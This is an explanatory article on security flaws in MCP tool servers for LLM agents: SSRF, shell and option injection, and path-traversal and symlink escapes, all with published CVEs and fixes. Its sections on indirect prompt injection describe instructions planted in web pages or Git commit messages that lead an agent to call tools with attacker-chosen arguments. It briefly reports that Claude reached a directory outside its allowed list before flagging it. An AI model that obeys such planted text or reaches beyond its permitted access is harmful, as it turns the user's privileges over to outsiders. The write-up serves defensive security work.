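# Request-side and return-side data flows as security boundaries in tool servers for LLM agents

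## How a tool server moves data in two directions

A tool server is a program through which a large language model (LLM) can run commands, read files, fetch web pages or query databases. An LLM agent is an application in which the model picks such actions itself, one after another, until it has finished a task. Tool servers most often communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) puts the number of MCP servers at nearly 60,000 after 16 months. The release announcement for the protocol's 28 July 2026 revision reports close to half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits for building clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

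Data passes through a tool server in two directions, and either can carry an attack. On the way in, a request's arguments can reach an operation that does damage, such as a shell command. On the way out, text the server fetched from elsewhere enters the model's prompt and can steer what the agent does next. Private data can also leave by this route. Hou and her colleagues treat these two flows, which they call request-side and return-side propagation, as two halves of one MCP server security problem.

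### One tool call from start to finish

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application the user sees, such as a chat assistant or a coding tool. It keeps the conversation, controls permissions and combines what the servers send back. The host creates one internal client for each server it connects to, and that client handles the MCP messages. The server offers the tools and may run on the user's machine or remotely.

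Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a news page, and the host is connected to fetch-mcp, a small open-source server for reading the web. The client first requests the server's list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments and their types. One tool, `fetch_html`, takes a web address and returns the page's HTML. The host places the tool descriptions in the model's context along with the user's request.

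From that text the model decides whether a tool would help, and if so it writes a tool call: a structured request with the tool's name and the arguments. Without its message number and version fields, the call looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "fetch_html",
    "arguments": { "url": "https://example.com/news" }
  }
}
```

The client sends the call to the server, where a function called the handler unpacks the arguments and does the work, in this case by requesting the page. The server then wraps the page's text in a result message and returns it to the client. The client passes the result to the host, which adds it to the model's context. The model then writes either an answer for the user or another tool call.

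Error messages from failed calls are also return-side data. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, recommends that clients pass these messages to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. A carelessly written message can include internal file paths or other details of the machine. Once a result arrives, the Model Context Protocol documentation leaves the host application to decide how to use the model and manage the returned context.

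### Sources, sinks, taint and guards

In software security, a source is a place where untrusted or sensitive data enters a program, and a sink is a place where such data can do harm. Taint analysis marks every value that comes from a source as tainted and follows the mark through the code. The mark passes to copies of the value, objects that contain it, functions that receive it as an argument, and results that those functions build from it. If a tainted value reaches a sink, the analysis reports the path. A guard is a check or transformation that a programmer added along the path to make the data safe, though it may not succeed.

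General-purpose analysis tools need a list of a program's sources and sinks, and the usual lists are incomplete for a tool server. Hou and colleagues define four classes of sources and sinks for MCP, two for each direction, and their analysis program, MCP-BiFlow, searches server code for paths between sources and sinks.

| Class | Role | Instance in `fetch_html` |
|---|---|---|
| Request arguments | Source, request side | The arguments in the tool call, including `url` |
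| Sensitive operations | Sink, request side | The outbound call to `fetch` |
| Externally obtained content | Source, return side | The body of the web server's response |
| Protocol-visible returns | Sink, return side | The text in the tool result |

Sensitive operations include running a command, evaluating code, opening a file, querying a database and sending a network request. Externally obtained content includes web responses, file contents, output from other programs, and logs.

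The fourth class is unusual because returning a string is harmless in most programs. Web pages are an exception, since a page sent to a browser can contain a script that the browser will run. Tool results pose a similar problem that is harder to filter, because a language model reads them and can treat an ordinary English sentence as an instruction.

### The path into fetch_html

Hou and colleagues use `fetch_html` as their running example, based on CVE-2025-65513, a publicly disclosed software flaw. The server first parses the tool call's arguments against a schema that requires `url` to be a well-formed web address. It passes the parsed values to the function `Fetcher.html`, which passes them to `_fetch`. `_fetch` tests whether the address is private and, if the test does not flag it, calls `fetch`, JavaScript's standard function for network requests. The address has moved through several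 variables, but it is still the one supplied in the tool call. The requester may also supply HTTP headers, the extra fields that accompany a web request, and these reach the same call to `fetch`.

The schema is the first of two guards on this path. It rejects a value such as `hello` but accepts both `https://example.com/news` and `http://192.168.0.10/status`, because both are well-formed URLs. The second URL points to a machine on a private network, such as one used internally by an office or a cloud provider. Outsiders cannot reach that machine, but a server running inside the network can. Making a server send a request to a destination the attacker chooses is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

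The function `is_ip_private` was meant to block requests to private addresses, but according to Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions &lt;1.1.0* (2025), the code passed it the whole web address instead of just the host name. A string that begins with `http://` is not an IP address, so the check let it through. The workaround is to call `is_ip_private` on the host name alone, and version 1.1.0 contains a fix. OSV's *GHSA-8fxj-2g9q-8fjw* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, lists every version up to 1.0.2 as affected and rates the flaw as medium severity, at 6.3 out of 10.

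A reviewer could easily miss this small mistake. The function has a reassuring name and is in the right place, and anyone who tested it with a bare address would have seen it work. Hou and colleagues cautiously leave the `url` value tainted after the check, because a guard's presence shows only what the programmer intended. *Fetch MCP Server*, by the server's developer, zcaceres, now lists protection against private and local addresses and against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a host name points to a different machine after the check.

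### Why a schema check is not a safety check

The schema did not help in `fetch_html` because it constrains the form of a value, and the danger was in what the value referred to. Most security-relevant arguments have the same problem. File paths, web addresses and database queries are all strings, so a harmful one has the same type as a harmless one.

| Argument | Ordinary value | Same type, different effect | Guard that tells them apart |
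|---|---|---|---|
| File path | `notes/today.txt` | `../payroll/today.txt` | Reduce the path to its true form, then check that it lies in the permitted folder |
| Web address | `https://example.com/news` | `http://192.168.0.10/status` | Accept only listed hosts, or build the address on a fixed base |
| Database query | `SELECT title FROM books` | `DELETE FROM books` | Keep the query fixed and let the requester supply only values |

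Hou and colleagues accept the guards in the last column, among others, as strong enough to discard a suspected flow. The first guard starts with canonicalisation, which resolves links and relative parts such as `..` before any comparison. The second, in its simplest form, is an allowlist, which permits a fixed set of values and refuses everything else.

Schemas can do some of this work. JSON Schema, which MCP uses, can restrict an argument to an allowlist of values. A number with an upper and lower limit is also fairly safe to accept. But a schema describes only the text of the argument. Whether a path stays inside a folder depends on the links on the disk, and whether a host name leads to a private machine depends on what the name resolves to at that moment. The handler has to check both, close to the operation.

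A valid schema can be very loose. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification illustrates an unrelated feature with a tool named `execute_sql`, whose `query` argument is a plain string described as "The SQL query to execute". This schema accepts every statement that the database understands, including one that deletes a table. The tool's author may want that, but then the protection has to come from the database account's permissions.

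### The path out of fetch_html

The return path starts when the web server answers. The handler reads the response body as text, truncates it to a maximum length and puts it in the `text` field of the tool result. Hou and colleagues trace this path backwards, from the returned field through the truncation function to the response body, to establish that the result depends on outside content and is not, for example, a fixed status message.

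Shortening is the only processing applied to the page before it reaches the model. By default, it limits a result to 5,000 characters, which keeps very long pages from filling the model's context but leaves ample room for an instruction. Other tools on the same server also strip out HTML tags, scripts and styles. This would matter for a browser but changes little for a language model, because an instruction in plain English contains no tags and passes through unchanged.

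In the vulnerable versions, the request side lets an outsider choose an internal page, and the return side delivers that page's text to the model. The text may then reach the user, a log or another tool's arguments. Repairing `is_ip_private` closes the request-side path but leaves the return-side path open. Even a correct version of fetch-mcp passes public content to the model, since returning web pages is the tool's purpose rather than a bug. How dangerous this is depends on what else the agent can do.

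Nearly all the confirmed cases that Hou and colleagues collected from advisories involve a concrete harmful operation on the request side, sometimes with returned content earlier in the attack chain. Return-side flows may be scarce in public records because advisories are written for flaws that can be fixed, and a server that accurately returns a hostile web page has often worked as designed. Counts of published flaws are therefore a poor measure of how common return-side risk is.

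### Who determines the arguments

In the simplest case, the user types an address and the model copies it into the tool call. The model can also choose arguments itself, by reasonable inference or by mistake. An outsider can determine them if the model reads the outsider's text and follows instructions in it. For security purposes, the requester is whoever determined the arguments, who may not be the user.

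An outsider gets into that position through indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that a model will read while it works for someone else. For example, a news page might contain an instruction for AI assistants to fetch a second address and add what they find to the summary. The model receives the user's request and the page as one sequence of text, with no reliable separation between data and instructions. If the model complies, its next tool call contains an argument that the attacker chose. Hou and colleagues use the term "mixed chain" for a path like this, in which returned content later becomes part of a harmful request.

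It is also normal for data to move from a result into a later argument. An agent that searches for a document and then opens it takes the document's name from the first result. The July revision of MCP relies on this movement more than earlier revisions did because it removed sessions from the protocol. The Model Context Protocol announcement advises a server that needs to keep state between calls to return an identifier, which the model then passes back as an argument. A defence that blocked all flow from results to arguments would break these tools.

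The server cannot easily tell a user's wish from an outsider's, because it receives the same message in either case. The Model Context Protocol architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, so no server can read what the user discussed with the model or with other servers. This protects privacy, but the conversation is also the only record of where an argument came from. Requests normally name the client program that sent them, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that nobody verifies this name and advises against using it for security decisions. Even a verified name would identify only the application, not the origin of the `url`.

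*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) concludes that servers must treat every tool-call parameter as untrusted. Syed observes that server authors tend to rely on the host to send vetted arguments, while hosts rely on servers to limit what their tools can do, so when both do this, neither side checks the arguments.

Hou and colleagues assume a limited attacker. In their threat model, honest people wrote the host, the client and the server, and nobody has broken into the machines they run on. The attacker cannot alter the server's code or how it was installed, but can send crafted input through the user interface or control something the server reads, such as a web page, a public code repository, a third-party service or a remote database. The model excludes servers written to deceive, poisoned software packages, misleading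 tool descriptions, and login and permission faults that do not show up as unsafe data flows. These dangers are real but need different remedies from unsafe flows, which an honest author can repair after learning of them.

An attacker with so little access can still do harm because the server has access of its own. Norm Hardy described this pattern in 1988 and called it "the confused deputy". His example was a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and it let users name a file for debugging output. When a user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler used its own permission to write to a file the user had no right to touch, and it had no way to tell whose authority it should apply.

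The vulnerable fetch-mcp is a deputy of the same kind. An outsider on the internet cannot open `http://192.168.0.10/status`, the server can, and a tool call turns the server's access into the outsider's. An agent adds a second deputy in front of the first. The model can call every tool that the host makes available to it, and the author of a web page, who can call none of them, may get the model to do so. (Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for an attack that obtains authorisation codes through a proxy server without the user's proper consent.)

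### What the specification requires

The tools page of the July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, limit the rate of tool calls and sanitise tool outputs. Input validation applies to the request side and output sanitisation to the return side. The page recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, validate results before passing them to the model, set time limits on calls and keep a log. The draft on the protocol's official site contains the same list, word for word.

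Like many internet standards, the specification uses MUST, in capitals, for an absolute requirement and SHOULD for one that an implementer may set aside for good reason. In this list, the absolute requirements apply to servers, while the client's checks, including the final check of a result before the model reads it, are recommendations. Having a human who can refuse tool calls is also a recommendation. The draft overview on the Model Context Protocol site states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and by the document's own convention only the capitalised form marks an absolute requirement. According to the overview, the protocol also cannot enforce its security principles.

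Syed's paper, published in June 2026, opens with the claim that the MCP specification "does not define normative security requirements". This is wrong as stated, because the November 2025 revision then in force (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already included the requirement that servers MUST validate all tool inputs. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force without its endorsement. Such drafts are valid for at most six months, and this one expires on 3 December 2026.

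The duties exist, but the list gives each only a few words and doesn't define when an input counts as valid or an output as sanitised. This is a better criticism than Syed's, though close to it. The vulnerable version of fetch-mcp validated its input twice, so its developer could have read the requirement, checked the code and concluded in good faith that the server complied. The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, made this more defensible criticism before the July revision, writing that the specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections".

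The specification has more exact rules, which developers can test code against, for references in a JSON Schema. A schema can refer to another schema at a web address, and a program that followed such references automatically would be open to the same forgery as `fetch_html`. The Model Context Protocol overview forbids fetching them automatically. If an implementer offers automatic fetching as an option, it must be off by default. It should also limit the time and size of fetches and accept only listed hosts, or at least reject local and private addresses. No comparable rule covers web addresses in tool arguments, though outside addresses reach servers far more often that way. Syed's draft proposes requiring the server to check the IP address that a host name resolves to at the moment of connection, and to repeat the check after every redirect.

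For returned data, the Model Context Protocol specification is most exact about structure. A tool may declare an output schema, and if it does, the server must return structured data that conforms to it. The specification's example is a weather tool that returns temperature and humidity as numbers and conditions as a string. The schema keeps instructions out of the numeric fields, but the string can contain any sentence and still conform. For a tool like `fetch_html`, whose whole output is one long string, an output schema would exclude almost nothing.

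## Shell commands in a text editor and a Git server

A shell interprets typed commands and can start any program that its user is allowed to run. Many tool servers do part of their work by composing a command as text and passing it to a shell. If the text includes an argument from a tool call, the requester may be able to add more commands. This flaw, called command injection, is by far the most common one that Hou and colleagues confirmed in open-source servers.

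One of their examples is mcp-server-text-editor, an MCP version of the text editor built into Anthropic's Claude models. Its tool accepts five commands: `view`, `create`, `str_replace`, `insert` and `undo_edit`. When `view` receives the path of a folder instead of a file, the server lists the folder's contents by calling `find`, a standard Unix program, through a shell. The command names give no sign that the tool runs other programs.

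### How a shell reads a path

Shortened, the line that does this is:

```js
execSync(`find "${filePath}" -type f -maxdepth 2 | sort`)
```

JavaScript replaces `${filePath}` with the path from the tool call, a step called interpolation. `execSync` then passes the finished string to a shell. Nothing in that string marks which characters came from the developer and which came from the requester.

The shell first divides the string into words and operators. Spaces separate words, a semicolon ends one command and begins another, and a vertical bar sends one program's output to the next. The shell then expands certain expressions. It replaces `$HOME` with the user's home folder, for example, and it replaces `$(date +%Y)` with the output of the program `date`, which it has to run to get that output. Only after these steps does it start `find`. Quotation marks switch off some of this processing,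 as a few harmless commands show:

| Text the shell receives | What runs |
|---|---|
| `find /tmp/my notes` | `find`, on two folders named `/tmp/my` and `notes` |
| `find "/tmp/my notes"` | `find`, on one folder named `/tmp/my notes` |
| `find /tmp ; date` | `find`, then `date` |
| `find "/tmp/$(date +%Y)"` | `date`, then `find` on the folder `/tmp/2026` |
| `find '/tmp/$(date +%Y)'` | `find`, on a folder literally named `$(date +%Y)` |

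The text editor's developer put double quotes around the path, which handles spaces and semicolons. Inside double quotes, though, the shell still expands expressions that begin with a dollar sign. If the path contains a double quote, the shell treats it as the closing quote and reads the rest as ordinary command text. Single quotes would prevent the expansion, but a path can contain a single quote too, so even a harmless folder name like `ana's notes` would break the command.

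The server checks that the path is absolute, which on Unix means that it starts with a slash. As Hou and colleagues point out, an absolute path can still contain characters that are special to the shell. For example, `/tmp/$(date +%Y)` passes the check.

The published code has one more obstacle to exploitation, which they don't discuss. Before calling the shell, the handler checks that the path is an existing folder. The check takes the name literally, so `/tmp/$(date +%Y)` passes only if a folder with that exact name exists. This makes the flaw harder to exploit than the interpolated line suggests, but doesn't rule it out, since Unix allows almost any character in a folder name and people often work with folders that someone else created.

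### The Git server and the Figma server

A second server, git-mcp-server, lets an agent work with Git, a version-control system. OpenCVE's *@cyanheads/git-mcp-server vulnerable to command injection in several tools* (2025) reports that the server put unvalidated input directly into command-line strings, where the shell interpreted `|`, `>` and `&&` as operators. The flaw, CVE-2025-53107, affected several tools that passed their input parameters to `exec`, the asynchronous version of `execSync`. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-53107 @cyanheads/git-mcp-server* lists all versions before 2.1.5 as affected.

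The patch replaced `exec` with `execFile`, as SentinelOne found from the code change. The two functions have similar names and behave quite differently. This made-up pair of lines, which switches a project to another branch, shows the change:

```js
exec(`git checkout ${branch}`)        // one string, read by a shell
execFile("git", ["checkout", branch]) // a program and a list, no shell
```

If `branch` is `main && date`, the first line switches to `main` and then prints the date. The second passes the whole string to Git as a branch name, and Git returns an error because it can't find that branch.

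Figma-Context-MCP gives coding agents access to designs made in Figma, a tool for designing websites and apps. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025) traces the flaw to the tool `get_figma_data`. Its function `fetchWithRetry` first tries to download data with `fetch`, which involves no shell. If that fails, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-53967*, the function runs the command-line program `curl` through `exec`. The advisory text that Strobes reproduces shows that the code puts the request's headers and web address into one command string, again with double quotes around the address.

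The shell command runs only after an error, so a developer who tested this tool on a working connection would never have reached it. Tests of normal behaviour are poor at finding such code, but taint analysis follows error paths like any others. Researchers found the flaw in July 2025, and version 0.6.3 fixed it that September. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-40054 · Unknown · Figma-Developer-Mcp* advises developers to use `execFile` instead of `exec`.

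### From escaping to library calls

The weakest remedy is escaping, which adds characters that make the shell treat the value literally. Correct escaping works, and most languages have a function for it. But the rules differ between shells, especially between Unix and Windows, and the developer has to apply them everywhere a value enters a command. The double quotes in the text editor and the Figma server look like incomplete attempts at escaping.

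An allowlist avoids the problem of special characters. The text editor already has one for its `command` argument, which must be one of five names. An allowlist is as safe as any remedy here, but it suits only arguments with a few known values, and nobody can list in advance every path a user might want to open.

Lists of permitted programs are much weaker. Flowise and Upsonic, two products for building agents, let users start only certain programs, such as `python`, `npm` and `npx`. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, a 2026 disclosure by a software security company, reports that the company's researchers got past both lists because some permitted programs have an option that runs another command. Flowise also stripped out special characters, but this didn't help because the permitted program, not a shell, ran the command. An allowlist of programs has to cover their arguments as well,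 and a general-purpose interpreter such as `python` probably doesn't belong on it.

Passing the arguments as a list, as `execFile` does, avoids the shell. The operating system starts the named program and gives it each argument as a separate string, so semicolons and dollar signs have no special meaning. This is better than escaping because the developer doesn't need to know which characters are dangerous. However, the text editor's command pipes the output of `find` into `sort`, which requires a shell. Without one, the server would have to sort the names itself, which takes one line of JavaScript.

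Often the server doesn't need to run another program. These servers run on Node.js, which has functions for reading folders, and mcp-server-text-editor could use them to list two levels of files. In the Figma server, `fetchWithRetry` first made a library call and could have retried it instead of running `curl`. Git is harder to replace because libraries that reimplement it tend to lack some of its features, so running it with a list of arguments may be the practical choice. A library call won't run a command hidden in a path, but it will still open the wrong file if the path points to one.

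### Values that a program reads as options

Passing arguments as a list keeps the shell from interpreting them, but the program that receives them can still treat a value as an option. Command-line programs usually do this when an argument begins with a hyphen. In the `execFile` line above, if `branch` is `--help`, Git shows its manual page instead of switching branches, even though no shell is involved and the value has no special characters.

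Option injection had worse effects in mcp-server-git, the MCP project's own Git server, which is separate from git-mcp-server. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) describes two tools, `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, that passed their arguments to Git unchecked. Both expected a ref, the name of a branch, tag or saved version. But Git's `--output` option for `git diff` writes the result to a file, so a requester who supplied that option instead of a ref could overwrite files with a tool meant only to display differences.

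The fix, in version 2025.12.18, rejects any value that begins with a hyphen and then uses Git to check that the value is a real ref. A bare `--`, which marks the end of the options in many programs, would be simpler but is little help here. Git uses it to separate refs from file names, so a ref has to come before it.

The same reasoning applies to the text editor's path check. The check is useless against a shell, but it would be quite effective if the server called `find` with a list of arguments, because a path that starts with a slash can't start with a hyphen.

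### Whether a local user gains anything

If the user is the only requester, command injection in a local server lets nobody do anything they couldn't already do, which is why developers sometimes call it harmless. The server runs under the user's own account, so a user who can insert `date` into a branch name could also run it in a terminal. The flaw might still cause accidents, as with `ana's notes`.

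According to the public record for CVE-2025-53107, a client "can be instructed to execute additional actions", for example through indirect prompt injection when someone asks it to read Git logs. A Git log contains the messages that contributors attach to their changes, and in a public project a contributor may be a stranger. If the model follows an instruction in a stranger's message and puts a second command in its next tool call, the stranger has run a program on a machine where they have no account. Hou and colleagues classify this flaw and the Figma flaw as mixed chains. Logs from other systems, such as Kubernetes pods, can also carry injected instructions.

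This reply depends on the stranger's message deceiving the model, which won't happen every time. It is also much weaker if the agent already has a tool for running any command, because the message could ask the agent to use that tool. But many host applications let users approve tools separately. A user who lets an agent list folders or read Git history without asking each time hasn't agreed to let it start arbitrary programs, but a command injection flaw lets it do so anyway.

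An attacker might not have needed the model to exploit the Figma server either. Koi, a security company, reports that the server, though run locally, listened on an open network port without authentication, so others on the same network could send it requests directly. This probably explains why two advisories on `fetchWithRetry` give such different severity scores. The Miggo entry gives 7.5 out of 10, assuming a complex attack that requires some user action. Zero Day Initiative's *Framelink Figma MCP Server fetchWithRetry Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), filed under a second identifier, gives 9.8, assuming a simple attack that requires no user action.

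A tool whose description offers the agent a terminal is different, because it is meant to run whatever command the requester supplies. No check on the argument could make it safe without making it useless, so protection has to come from the user's approval and from limits on what the server's account can do. Such a tool can still have an injection flaw if it promises to restrict commands, for example to Git commands only, and a requester can bypass that restriction.

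### The dispute over launch settings

In April 2026 OX Security made a much larger claim about how a client starts a local server. With MCP's stdio transport, the client launches the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The client's settings specify the program to launch and a list of arguments, for example `python` and `myapp.py`. The issue is that whoever writes the settings chooses the program, rather than escaping, since the arguments are already a list.

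OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" in MCP and attributes it to a design decision by Anthropic. According to OX's technical account, Anthropic's software kits run whatever command they receive, and return an error only afterward if the program isn't an MCP server. OX's researchers found products that let people enter launch settings on a web page, in some cases without logging in. Other products offered only remote servers on the page but accepted a stdio setting if someone edited the request by hand. The researchers ran commands on six live production platforms, and their work led to at least ten CVEs.

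OX Security asked Anthropic to change the protocol or the kits in ways that would protect every product built on them. One change would let developers define the permitted commands in advance, so that users could only choose among them. Another would add a setting, with a name like `allow_unsafe_command_execution`, that developers would have to switch on deliberately.

Anthropic declined, telling OX that launching a program is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a competing security product, reproduces the reply. According to OX, Anthropic also considered developers responsible for sanitising input. The blog post adds that after OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security documentation to recommend caution with stdio adapters.

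Model Context Protocol's general *Security Policy*, which is not a response to OX, explains this position. A malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", so the kit doesn't try to protect the client and server from each other. The policy also states that the stdio transport is not a sandbox.

Anthropic's position is sound when the owner of a machine writes the launch settings, because starting a program that the owner picked is no more a flaw here than in a terminal. OX's figure of more than 150 million downloads is therefore a poor measure of exposure, since most of those copies may never take launch settings from a stranger. Its count of over 7,000 publicly accessible servers is more relevant. OX also has a commercial interest, as it sells a product that detects this pattern in customers' code.

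The position is weaker once someone else can write the settings, as a public web form openly allows. OX's advisory also describes a coding tool whose agent could edit its own launch settings. Instructions on a web page could lead the agent to add an entry, and the tool would then start the program named there without asking the user. Archestra, another software vendor, argues that stdio assumes a single trusted caller and that this assumption fails as soon as two users share a server.

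OX's remedies belong less clearly in the kit. A list of permitted programs would have the weakness that OX itself demonstrated in Flowise and Upsonic. A list of complete commands, including arguments, would work, but only the developer of each product knows what should be on it, and that developer can already write one. The opt-in setting would block nothing by itself, but it would warn developers when they connect a web form to the launch settings. The number of products with this mistake is a fair argument for having such a warning.

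A separate Model Context Protocol proposal addresses the client that launches the server. It notes that the specification did not cover "one-click" installation, in which a client can run an embedded command before the user has seen it, and it calls for clients to show the command and get the user's consent. This would help a person installing a server on their own computer, but not a public website where the attacker is the one approving the command.

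## File paths in the reference filesystem and Git servers

A server that opens files through a library call avoids the shell but must still decide which files a requester may open. Two servers from the MCP project let the user set this limit. The filesystem server reads, writes and lists files in directories that the user names at launch. mcp-server-git, whose option injection flaw was described earlier, has a `--repository` setting for the one Git repository it should work on. NVD's *CVE-2026-27735 Detail*, an entry in the US government's flaw database, describes the project's collection as reference implementations, which other developers can study and copy. In both servers, requesters could get past the limit, a flaw called path traversal.

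### A path that begins with the right letters

Suppose Ana starts the filesystem server with one allowed directory, `/home/ana/garden`. Beside it is `/home/ana/garden-letters`, which she wants to keep private. Until July 2025, the server's test came down to this comparison:

```js
requested.startsWith("/home/ana/garden")
```

`startsWith` compares characters and has no notion of a directory, so the two directories look alike to it:

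| Requested path | Begins with the allowed text | Lies in the allowed directory |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/garden/plan.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `/home/ana/garden-letters/may.txt` | Yes | No |
| `/home/ana/taxes.txt` | No | No |

The server resolved `..` before comparing paths, so it correctly rejected `/home/ana/garden/../taxes.txt`. The error was in the comparison, which failed to distinguish `garden-letters` from `garden`. A path is a series of names separated by slashes, and a membership test has to compare whole names. The usual test accepts either the allowed directory itself or a path that begins with that directory plus a slash, here `/home/ana/garden/`. According to Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110*, the patch added such a test.

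GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) recommends upgrading to release 2025.7.1. In *EscapeRoute*, a write-up for the security company Cymulate, Beber says that he sent his report on 30 March 2025 and that the patch came out on 1 July. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server*, a blog post by a former Microsoft file-system developer, describes finding the same flaw independently.

The flaw exposed only files and directories whose names began with an allowed name, but people often name copies this way, as in `garden-old` or `garden-backup`.

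### Links that lead out of the directory

A symbolic link is a file that holds the path of another file or directory. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the target instead. Suppose `/home/ana/garden/may.txt` is a link to `/home/ana/garden-letters/may.txt`. The link's own path is inside the allowed directory, so it passes even a correct membership test, and the server then opens one of Ana's letters.

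A server that checks the path first and resolves links only when it opens the file always has this problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records the same problem in a different filesystem server.

The reference server was more careful, and failed anyway. Its function `validatePath` called `realpath`, which returns a path with all links resolved, and compared the result with the allowed directories. Beber traced the failure to the error handling. With the comparison itself corrected, Ana's link would have gone through the old code like this:

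1. `realpath` turns the link into `/home/ana/garden-letters/may.txt`.
2. That path is outside the allowed directory, so the code raises an "access denied" error.
3. An error handler a few lines further down catches it. The developer had written this handler for new files, because `realpath` also raises an error when a file doesn't exist yet.
4. The handler checks the parent directory of the path in the request, `/home/ana/garden`, and finds it acceptable.
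5. The function returns the original path, and the server opens it and follows the link.

The code detected the escape but then handled the error it raised to deny access as if the file were missing. A handler like this should run only when the error is "no such file" and should pass every other error on. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists the same fixed release, 2025.7.1.

Someone has to put the symbolic link there first. Beber did this from a terminal, as a user with few privileges on a machine where a more privileged user ran Claude. On a single-user computer, a link could arrive in a downloaded archive or a Git repository, since Git can store symbolic links. A September 2026 report on a third filesystem server, posted to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), mentions synced directories as another route. According to the same report, the reference server, which has about 2.8 million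 downloads a month, validates each entry again as it traverses a directory tree.

During Beber's tests, Claude accessed a directory that was not on the server's list of allowed directories and only afterwards flagged this as a possible "security vulnerability".

### Canonicalise, test membership, open

These cases lead to a procedure with three steps, and the order matters.

1. **Canonicalise both paths.** The server resolves links and relative parts in the requested path and in the allowed directory. It needs to do both because the allowed directory may itself involve a link. On a Mac, for example, `/tmp` is a link to `/private/tmp`, and a comparison of one form with the other would refuse legitimate requests. For a new file, the server canonicalises the parent directory and adds the file's name.
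2. **Test membership.** The server accepts the allowed directory itself or a path that continues it after a slash, and refuses everything else.
3. **Open the file that passed the test.** Nobody should be able to substitute another file between the test and the opening.

In JavaScript, the first two steps take three lines for a file that already exists:

```js
const root = await fs.realpath(allowedDirectory)
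const real = await fs.realpath(requested)
const inside = real === root || real.startsWith(root + path.sep)
```

The last step is much harder. Zealynx's glossary entry *TOCTOU (Filesystem)* describes a "time of check to time of use" (TOCTOU) attack. A server correctly finds that a path is safe, but before it opens the file, an attacker with write access replaces the file with a link, and the server opens the link's target instead.

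Miggo reports that the July 2025 patch dealt with this for writes. When the server creates a file, it now tells the operating system to reject the operation if anything with that name already exists, including a link. This also covers links whose target doesn't exist yet, which `realpath` reports as missing files. When the server changes an existing file, it writes the new text to a temporary file and renames it over the old one. If an attacker has put a link there in the meantime, the rename replaces the link and leaves its target unchanged.

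Neither technique protects reads, and both protect only the last name in the path. If an attacker replaces a directory earlier in the path with a link, the operating system follows that link before it reaches the file name. One remedy is to open the allowed directory once, keep it open, and open everything else relative to it while refusing any step that leads outside. Linux has had a single system call for this since 2020. But the filesystem server runs on Node.js, whose standard file functions take a whole path each time, so the server's developers would need additional code for each operating system.

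A server can instead open the file first and then check the path the operating system reports for it. This works for reading, because a later swap doesn't affect a file that is already open. It works less well for writing, because opening a file for writing can create or empty it before the check runs.

None of these methods can detect hard links. A hard link is a second, equally valid name for the same file, so there is no "true" path to resolve. If a file has one name inside the allowed directory and another outside, the inside name will still pass the check after canonicalisation.

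How much the gap matters depends on who can change files while the server is running. On a personal computer, an attacker who can swap a directory at the right moment is probably already running programs there and has easier options. The danger is greater on shared machines, in synced directories, and where the server has more privileges than the people who can write to its directories.

The reference server still has open problems of this kind on Windows. *Why does the official MCP filesystem server keep breaking on Windows?* (2026), a page by AgentKit Works, a vendor of agent add-ons, listed four unresolved issues in November 2026. Two affect security, one a way to bypass path validation and the other a gap involving swapped parent directories that an earlier fix only partly closed.

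### Five ways out of one Git repository

The Git server's limit is simpler to state, since `--repository` names a single place. The project has had to repair it in four releases so far:

| Fixed in | What a tool call could reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2025.9.25 | Any directory, by turning it into a repository | Removed the tool `git_init` |
| 2025.12.18 | Any existing repository | Compares the requested path with `--repository` |
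| 2025.12.18 | Any writable file, through an option in place of a branch name | Rejects values that begin with a hyphen and checks that the rest are real refs |
| 2026.1.14 | Files outside the repository, through `..` in a list of files to add | Leaves the check to Git's own command line |
| 2026.10.28 | A repository elsewhere, through a nested `.git` file | New release |

Most of the server's tools take a `repo_path` argument. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by Cyata, the security company that found the 2025 flaws, shows that the code opened whatever repository this argument named without comparing it with `--repository`, so setting that option did not limit which repositories the tools could open. This flaw is CVE-2025-68145. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the fix resolves both paths, following links, and then checks that the requested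 path is inside the allowed one. Miggo's *CVE-2025-68145* adds that the check runs at the start of every tool call, so developers don't have to add it to each new tool.

The other Git tools needed an existing repository, but `git_init` could create one in any directory the server could access, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025). Cyata's researchers realised that they could turn a private directory into a repository and then use the server's ordinary tools to read its files into the model's context. The project removed `git_init` on the grounds that the server should work only on existing repositories. This is the most thorough repair in the table because it leaves no `git_init` arguments to check.

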